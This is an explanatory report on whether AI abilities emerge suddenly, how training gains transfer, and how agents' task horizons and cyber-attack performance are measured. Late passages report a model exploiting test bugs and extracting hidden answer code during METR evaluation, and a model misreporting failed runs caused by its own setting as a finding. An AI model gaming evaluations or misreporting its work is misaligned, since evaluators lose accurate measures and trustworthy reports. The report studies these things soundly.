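Suppose during reinforcement learning a model repairs programs by running a test, reading the error message and trying again until the test passes. The developer only wanted repaired programs, but the model may also get better at planning, diagnosing failures and persisting, all of which would help an attacker. The argument holds only if these skills carry over to tasks outside the training.

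Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this on Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone, rewarding only correct answers, and another to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions to the same problems. Then they tested both copies on other subjects.

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning on maths | After imitating maths solutions |
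|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Planning for agents (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |

The large planning gain is hard to interpret. The original model had only been pretrained, so it may have been bad at giving answers in the required form, and imitation produced just as large an improvement. The programming result is better evidence, because reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score by 11 points while imitation lowered it. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models trained for reasoning. In most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other subjects, but they transferred much more reliably in models trained by reinforcement learning.

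How well gains from training transfer also depends on the subject. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a review of training environments, concludes that gains transfer well among mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, but that training on abstract logic helps very little in other subjects. Training only on very hard problems can worsen performance on easier problems in a related subject.

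Experiments with agents give less support to the idea of easy transfer. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one simulated environment at a time and tested it in others. The environments were an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, household chores and a science laboratory. The model improved greatly in the environment it trained in, but its success rate fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons involving other environments. After training on the box puzzle, for instance, its success rate in the shop dropped from 34.4% to 15.0%.

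The losses were smaller when the training environment required long plans and contained a lot of information to sort through. Liu and colleagues also found that adding irrelevant details to the training environment helped. With this change, the model trained on the box puzzle succeeded in the shop 24.8% of the time, still less often than before it trained on the puzzle.

A likely reason for the difference between the two studies is the breadth of the training tasks. Mathematics and programming share a great deal with each other and with the pretraining data, whereas pushing boxes has little to do with shopping. Commercial developers also train in many environments at once. Kimi Team, for example, describes a joint reinforcement-learning stage that used both real and synthetic environments. Training on such a mixture should reduce the damage that Liu and colleagues observed, but neither study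 tested this, and neither measured hacking or persistence. For now, it is reasonable to expect a model that trains heavily on software tasks to improve at similar tasks, such as exploiting software, but there is much less reason to expect it to improve at everything.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a dangerous skill directly, without anyone intending it. The News International reports that Moonshot found tasks about researching software vulnerabilities already mixed into its reinforcement-learning environments. A developer with an enormous collection of training tasks may be rewarding a skill without knowing that some of the tasks involve it.

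### The case that these abilities are not really new

Some researchers think talk of hidden abilities is mistaken. Lu and colleagues tested many models for *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024) and concluded that the abilities others had called emergent come from a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and linguistic knowledge. They took this as evidence against hidden dangerous skills. If a model can do an unfamiliar task only when somebody shows it how, that person has to know what they are looking for, so the model is unlikely to surprise its developer with a skill it had all along.

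This warning against reading too much into a test score applies to some of the evidence above. For instance, the Skill-Mix prompts include a definition and an example of each skill, so GPT-4 could have succeeded partly by learning from the prompt. The researchers estimated that many of the combinations were new, which is evidence against simple memorisation but does not rule out learning from the prompt.

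Lu and colleagues' conclusion is harder to extend to the reasoning models and agents that followed. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, training changed the model's parameters while the programming test stayed the same, so the higher score must have come from the training and not from better examples in the prompt.

Agents provide a tougher test, because they have to work out a long series of steps. In the exploit phase of CyberDualEval, an agent receives the program, a description of the flaw and a goal. It does not receive a finished attack to copy. Memory could still account for part of its success, since the test uses flaws that are already public and some have published exploits. Memory cannot account for exploits of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Saebo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit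 sophisticated zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, including for engineers with no security background, who got working exploits overnight. Those engineers could hardly have taught the model how to do it. (Whether Anthropic should have expected this ability is a separate dispute.)

The model probably still relied on general knowledge of programming and security, which it had picked up from text and applied to a new case. This explains how an unplanned capability arises and gives no reason to doubt that one exists.

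Even where learning in the prompt fully explains a capability, this offers limited reassurance, because a malicious user can supply good prompts and an agent collects much of its own prompt as it works. Lu and colleagues' account therefore suggests that a model is less likely to start hacking spontaneously, but it does little to show that a model could not hack if a person or a badly chosen goal led it to.

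### Why this does not yield a forecast

All of this gives developers reason to expect unplanned capabilities, but does not show which ones will appear or when. Arora and Goyal's theory predicts a rough order, since skills that are common in the training data should reach a given level sooner than rare ones. But a scaling law describes average error over all text, so the theory does not predict how quickly error will fall on programming or chemistry. The average could improve steadily while a model made little progress in one field and a lot in another. The theory also does not predict whether a particular ability will improve gradually or suddenly.

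*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that such forecasts are practically impossible. It compares neural networks to the weather, where tiny differences grow into large ones. It cites an experiment in which changing one starting parameter by about one part in ten billion altered the trained network as much as randomising all of them. The comparison goes a bit too far, because two networks can differ in their details and still have much the same abilities, just as two summers can have different storms and similar average temperatures. Scaling laws would not work if training were chaotic in every respect.

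In a simple enough case, researchers can even calculate the timing. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a stripped-down transformer on a minimal copying task. Changes along only three directions in its parameters explained how an induction head formed. The time this took grew with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long. They could calculate this because they already knew which skill they were looking for and had reduced the network and the task to a few parts. Nobody has a comparable calculation for when a trillion-parameter model will learn to break into a web browser.

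## Are sudden jumps in ability real?

Some sudden jumps are real, but many of the best-known ones came from how researchers scored the tests. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, steady improvement can look like a leap. Later experiments found abrupt changes that remain even when tests give partial credit, though mostly in small models learning simple tasks.

### The original claim

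*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near the level of random guessing until models pass some threshold size, then rises well above that level. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted no progress.

One of their examples is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers. It involves adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. Sums with four or five digits required the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters.

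Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed, so failure in large models did not mean that larger ones would also fail.

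These thresholds depend on how developers train the models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models at least twice its size did little better than guessing. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason.

### How marking can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a different explanation. Suppose a model has to write an answer of n tokens and gets each one right with probability p. If its mistakes are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^n. The table shows this probability for a ten-token answer.

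| Chance of getting each token right | Answers entirely right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

The first and last columns improve steadily. The middle column goes from almost zero to more than half, although it describes the same three models. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will usually get none right, the same score as a model with no ability.

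Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to a simple scaling law for the prediction error L of a model with N parameters:

L = (N / c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The chance of getting a token right is p = e^(−L), so the chance of getting all n tokens right is e^(−nL). Because n multiplies L, a model needs a lower L to get the same score on longer answers. A model gets 37% of ten-token answers right when L is 0.1, but L must fall to 0.05 for it to get 37% of twenty-token answers right. This would explain why GPT-3 needed more parameters for longer sums.

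Applying the formula in reverse to GPT-3's results for three-digit addition gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on each digit. The last column shows this estimate, assuming three-digit answers and independent mistakes.

| Parameters | Sums entirely right | Implied chance of getting each digit right |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

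Accuracy per digit doubles when the model roughly doubles in size, and doubles again when it then grows thirteenfold. This does not suggest a sudden acceleration. The figures are approximate because GPT-3 does not always process numbers one digit at a time and errors in neighbouring digits tend to occur together.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already getting better at predicting the correct answer while their scores stayed flat. But they thought marking didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer.

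Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. A model gets the mark if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% takes the score from zero to full marks. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the total score jumps even though the probabilities barely change.

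### Re-marking the same answers

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models of different sizes two kinds of arithmetic problem. With all-or-nothing marking, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then marked the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, remove or replace to correct each one. The jump disappeared and performance improved smoothly with size. When they used all-or-nothing marking with many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

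"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analysed published BIG-Bench results because most of the other models with reported jumps were not available to query. BIG-Bench uses 39 preferred measures of performance, and the claimed emergent abilities appeared under only four of them. More than 92% appeared under just two, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. This concentration is informative because BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so the jumps could have appeared under other measures too. BIG-Bench also covers at least 220 tasks and about ten families of models, so a few combinations of task and model family might seem to show a jump by chance.

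LaMDA's answers were public, so the researchers could rescore them. They chose tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple-choice grading. The jumps disappeared again when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

The researchers also created jumps on purpose. They trained transformers of various sizes to recognise handwritten characters, and accuracy rose steadily with size. When they gave credit only for classifying every character in a short sequence correctly, the same kind of model seemed to acquire the skill suddenly as size increased. As far as they knew, nobody had previously reported emergent abilities in image recognition.

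This work won Schaeffer and colleagues an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported Schaeffer's view that the work could perhaps put one worry about AI to rest. The researchers are more cautious in the paper, where they write that earlier claims of emergence may be a mirage but explicitly do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

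### Tipping points that survive finer marking

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, the average prediction error on the training text. Size alone is a poor guide to what a model has learned, because a small model trained on a lot of data can outperform a larger one trained on less.

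Researchers trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, performance improved from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in each language.

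To check whether the marking method caused the tipping point, Du and colleagues re-marked the two exams with two continuous measures: the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score. The tipping point remained under both.

A model's Brier score can improve, however, without the model gaining any knowledge. For each question, the score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the right value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. Consider two models that know nothing about a four-option exam whose correct answers are spread evenly. The first always chooses A with complete certainty and averages 1.5. The second always gives each option 25% and averages 0.75. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows only that a model has become less overconfident, and real knowledge begins to show below 0.75.

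Du and colleagues think this undermines the LaMDA result. They read the published graphs as showing that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown, which would mean that the jump was real. Their reading depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores, so it weakens the LaMDA result but doesn't overturn it.

Du and colleagues found that performance stays flat and then climbs gradually. This satisfies the definition in Wei and colleagues, but it is not a sudden jump from near zero to high performance. The pattern can still mislead a developer, who cannot tell from the flat part that improvement is about to start. The figure of 2.2 is specific to the training text Du and colleagues used and how they divided it into tokens, so another developer could not use it as a warning level.

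### The role of luck in training

Most graphs of ability against size show one trained model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models instead and found that luck explains some of the jumps. A number called a random seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. Two models can have the same design and training setup except for their seeds.

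In their main experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers to see whether they had learned a general method or could only handle familiar lengths. To make the task learnable, they had the models write each answer from the last digit backwards, as people do on paper, and supplied markers showing which digits belonged together. They trained 200 models of each size and counted a model as successful if it got more than 20% of the 40-digit sums exactly right.

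At many sizes, the models scored either high or very low. As size increased, the share of successful models and their average score rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

Suppose a researcher trains one model at each of four increasing sizes, and the chances of the models learning a skill are 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The most likely result is that the two smaller models fail and the two larger ones succeed, which looks like a threshold at the third size. Another researcher using different random seeds might see the skill appear at the second size, or see it appear, disappear and return.

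The addition experiment also had a real threshold. Highly successful models appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, or once each layer had two attention heads. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. The threshold was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so researchers who trained only one model at each size would probably have overestimated it.

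All-or-nothing marking does not fully explain the split into two groups. Zhao and colleagues also measured each model's error on the worst token of each answer, since one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong. The models still formed two groups on this measure, which has no pass mark.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so they approximated this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, using different random values each time.

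| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Scores of the 80 models on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly close to 0% |
| 10% | One group close to 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

Random guessing gives 25%, so a model scoring near 0% was failing to give valid answers. The two groups therefore differed more in their ability to answer in the required form than in their knowledge of the subjects. At the 10% mixture, the groups also differed on a continuous measure of prediction error. Yet the models' overall training loss, the usual measure of progress, formed a single smooth cluster and didn't show which models had recovered the skill. A version of Qwen with three times as many parameters recovered the skill consistently from the same mixture.

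So the tipping point on MMLU might only reflect when a model learns to handle multiple-choice questions. But Du and colleagues attribute the delay on MMLU to its harder questions, noting that their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. Both explanations could be partly right.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in grammar. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. The correct rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Models with three layers got around 70% of such sentences right, applying neither rule consistently. Extra layers made the models more consistent, but not always correct. Most models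 with six layers were right every time, but a few were wrong every time.

It is unclear how much luck matters for the largest models. These experiments used tiny networks or a damaged half-billion-parameter model, and luck may matter less when a model has far more capacity than a skill requires. Developers can rarely check, because they cannot afford to train their best model 200 times. Luck did matter in the small models, so if one small model lacks a dangerous skill, that is weak evidence that another of the same size would lack it.

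### Sudden learning within one training run

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* provides some of the most direct evidence of sudden changes inside a model. Its experiments used Pythia, a set of public language models whose developers saved copies of each model throughout training. They covered five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each.

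One task was to complete a repeated sequence. The researchers tracked a continuous measure, the probability the model gave the correct next token. It stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy and the next, a gap of at most 1,000 steps in a run of 143,000. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never made the jump. All the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

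The researchers then took the copy saved just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in some of its heads with those from the copy saved just after. Changing at most 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The way the tasks were marked cannot explain this result, because the change was inside the model. However, all these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary.

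Overall prediction error falls smoothly even if individual skills arrive this abruptly. One explanation, called the quantization model, is that a language model learns a very large number of small skills, each suddenly but at a different time. Any one skill hardly affects the average, so the total looks smooth. A company that watches only the overall error could then miss when a particular skill appears.

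In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) report an abrupt change in an even smaller model. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. The variety of its misspelled words peaked at about the same time and then collapsed. The ordinary loss curve showed no sign of either change.

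This is weaker evidence than the Pythia experiments. Hong and Hong tested one design on one small collection of text, and they studied the model's output but not what had changed inside it. They argue that their continuous statistics answer the objection from Schaeffer and colleagues, but they generally produced the text by taking the most likely character at each step. This method introduces its own threshold, because a character is chosen every time it is even slightly more likely than the alternatives. A gradual change in the probabilities could therefore have produced a sudden change in the text.

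### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of jump. The original claim was that abilities jump as models get larger, and Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is poor evidence of this. The clearest abrupt changes under continuous measures occur during a training run, or between models of the same size with different seeds. Those findings show that scoring doesn't cause every jump, but they don't show that the skill jumped with model size in the arithmetic examples.

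*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, takes a similar position. It accepts that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, and says it is still an open question which ones reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends several checks before anyone claims emergence, including using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for internal changes that precede the visible jump.

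The experiments above tested arithmetic, exam questions, grammar and copying, not dangerous capabilities. They show that sudden jumps are possible, but they don't show that hacking ability or weapons knowledge would appear suddenly.

### Which score matters for danger

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under all-or-nothing scoring but rises smoothly under a finer measure. The finer measure is usually more informative for research on how models learn, but the all-or-nothing score may be the right one for judging danger, because an attacker who almost breaks into a bank gets no money.

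In the ten-token example, raising p from 50% to 95% turns an attack that almost never works into one that works 60% of the time. That is a qualitative change in what an attacker can achieve, and it is real even though someone who measured the steady rise in p might have forecast it.

All-or-nothing scores can also make a model look safer than it is, because attackers can try again. An attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average at a success rate of 0.1%, about nine at 11%, and fewer than two at 60%. If attempts are easy to repeat and nobody notices the failures, 1,000 attempts at 0.1% give a better than 60% chance of at least one success. This is roughly the situation of an attacker who practises on a private copy of some software. Against a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the success rate on the first few attempts matters much more.

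Partial credit is the better guide when a person can correct the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives ten steps for making a toxic chemical and gets two of them wrong. A novice who follows them will probably fail, but a trained chemist may notice and correct both errors. An all-or-nothing test would record no ability, even though the model had saved the chemist most of the work.

How sudden a jump seems also depends on how far apart the models are in size. GPT-3's leap on three-digit addition came between two neighbouring models of very different sizes. Models of intermediate size would probably have had intermediate scores, but OpenAI had not trained any in that series. A company that greatly increases the scale of its next model could face the same surprise even if ability improves smoothly with scale. The surprise is likely to be greater when a task requires getting many steps right,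 as agents' tasks often do.

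## What changes when a model works as an agent?

An agent can complete longer and harder tasks than a chatbot built on the same model, because it can act, check the result and correct its mistakes. Over a long task, a small gain in the reliability of each step can turn near-certain failure into likely success. Agents have improved very fast at tasks that a computer can score, but they are still well short of a competent employee at work that needs judgement.

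### What the loop adds to a fixed model

A chatbot that writes instructions for moving a company's website to a new server has to guess details such as which database the company uses. An agent can look them up with its tools, then load the new site to check that the move worked.

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to supply the memory. Van Duijn and colleagues list this record-keeping as one of the harness's functions. A harness can save notes to a file and give them back to the model hours later, so a task can involve far more text than the model can take in at once.

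Agents also use much more computing time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's median researcher had agent usage worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% from September. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the agents' daily working time per researcher had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days.

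One person can run many copies of an agent. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Copies are most useful for work that divides easily, such as searching a thousand files for security flaws. They help less with debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals the next problem.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

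If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, it completes all n steps with probability p^n. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step therefore completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. The same formula applies to a ten-token answer, where each token is a step.

Now suppose the agent notices every failed step and retries it once, with the same odds. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens one time in 10,000. The chance of completing all 100 steps rises to 99%, although the model is no better at any single attempt.

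| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% (or 99% with one retry) | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent has a 50% chance of completing. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it extends that length from 69 steps to 138. This can make a whole class of tasks feasible without the model learning any new skill.

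Retrying works only if the agent notices its mistakes. An agent that notices half of its mistakes completes the 100-step task 60% of the time, and one that notices nine in ten completes it 90% of the time. Training a model to check its work could therefore improve its abilities as much as training it to make fewer mistakes.

All these figures assume that steps are equally difficult and fail independently, which is often untrue of real steps. An agent that misunderstands how a network is arranged may make the same mistake on every attempt. Some errors also can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or setting off an alarm. But failing at many steps doesn't matter much, because the agent can reach its goal by another route.

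The assumption matters because two agents can have the same success rate for different reasons. If an agent completes 37% of its tasks and fails the rest because of random slips, retries would help it a great deal. They would not help an agent with the same success rate that lacks a skill the remaining tasks require.

### How long a task can agents complete?

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, proposed measuring models by their 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

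METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt each task six times. For each model, METR fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If b is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon completes 10-hour tasks 80% of the time.

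OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. METR's tests were too easy to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably by May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore added much longer tasks for METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks on the new tests that take a person about a working week.

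The horizon's growth has also accelerated. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, roughly tripling each year. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase each year.

METR's results for GPT-5 also show that failures on real tasks are far from independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. Running GPT-5 again would therefore have turned few of its failures into successes.

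### How far to trust the time horizon

One weakness of METR's time horizons is the uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the others. Most of the times in the November update are also estimates. The blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for this uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every recalculation.

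At the current rate of growth, an error of that size corresponds to only about four months of progress, so the trend is much more trustworthy than any single value. However, the doubling time could be wrong if METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated progress while models were in that range, but it is no reason to discount their more recent gains on tasks of many hours.

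METR's choices also affect the measured time horizons. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Cheating caused a bigger problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. Counting them as failures makes sense when measuring programming skill, but it ignores the security skill needed to get into hidden files.

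### More computing time for the same attack

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, examines how computing time affects AI agents' hacking. The institute used two cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. An attacker needs 32 steps to take over the corporate network and seven to disrupt the industrial control system. The institute tested seven models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o of August 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026, with different limits on how many tokens they could use.

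Each tenfold increase in tokens let the agents complete roughly the same number of additional steps, and the researchers saw no levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised the number of steps completed by up to 59%. An attacker can increase the token budget without any extra expertise.

Newer models made a bigger difference than larger budgets. With 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. That sounds like two-thirds of the attack, but the later steps are harder, and a human expert would need about six hours to get that far and 14 to finish. (Claude Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete the whole attack.)

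On the industrial system, the newest models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps. Neither cyber range had active defenders, so extra tokens would probably help less against a company that monitors its network.

### The same model in different software

Changing only the harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, can greatly improve the model's performance. ARC-AGI-3 tests agents in unfamiliar games without telling them the rules. Its standard version deletes the model's reasoning after every move so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in that version, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

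This is one test, and the organisation behind it points out that its games are closed worlds with fixed rules. The standard version also removes a kind of memory that would help an agent in ordinary use, so the gap is partly due to that restriction. Performance on other tasks may improve much less. But a safety test can restrict an agent in the same way. If testers use a harness without memory and a criminal builds one with it, the criminal's agent will be more capable than the one that passed the test.

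METR tries to reduce this problem by running each new model on a small set of practice tasks. It chooses a suitable harness, sometimes a commercial one such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and fixes failures caused by the set-up before the real test.

A capability therefore depends on the system around the model as well as on the model itself. A claim that a model can break into a corporate network is incomplete without the tools, the token budget and the number of attempts. A model's abilities can also grow after its release, because users can build better software around it without retraining it. But the model still sets much of the limit on what the system can do. On the corporate range, Opus 4.6 completed almost six times as many steps as GPT-4o on the same budget, while a tenfold increase in budget raised the number of steps completed by at most 59%.

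### Agents do worse on real work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike most jobs. The November update therefore included work that requires judgement, such as designing new tests for AI. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier.

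OpenAI's records of its own research show rapid improvement from a much lower starting point.

| Human time the task would need | Agents' success in March 2026 | Agents' success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates grew proportionally more on longer tasks, as expected when success depends on completing many steps. But if steps failed independently, doubling a task's length would square its chance of success, so a 46% success rate would fall to about 21%. The actual rate is 35%, perhaps because the agents recover from many errors or because some long tasks are easy for them. The type of work also matters. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

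In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such records to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

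Part of this gap comes from how each side measures time. METR's figures describe people new to a project, and an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this, but even a tenfold difference would not fully explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. OpenAI also warns that its staff may give agents different tasks as the agents improve. If those tasks are harder, the success rate will understate progress. The gap is real, but its exact size is uncertain, and so is Naam's claim that it is widening.

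Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested agents on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the staff's standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

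In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. More retries would not have helped, because the agent did not recognise that anything had gone wrong.

Epoch's result is a strong reason not to infer from a week-long time horizon that agents can do a week of anyone's job. It is less informative about progress, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, so "None" describes only the tasks that remained. For example, Epoch dropped a chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

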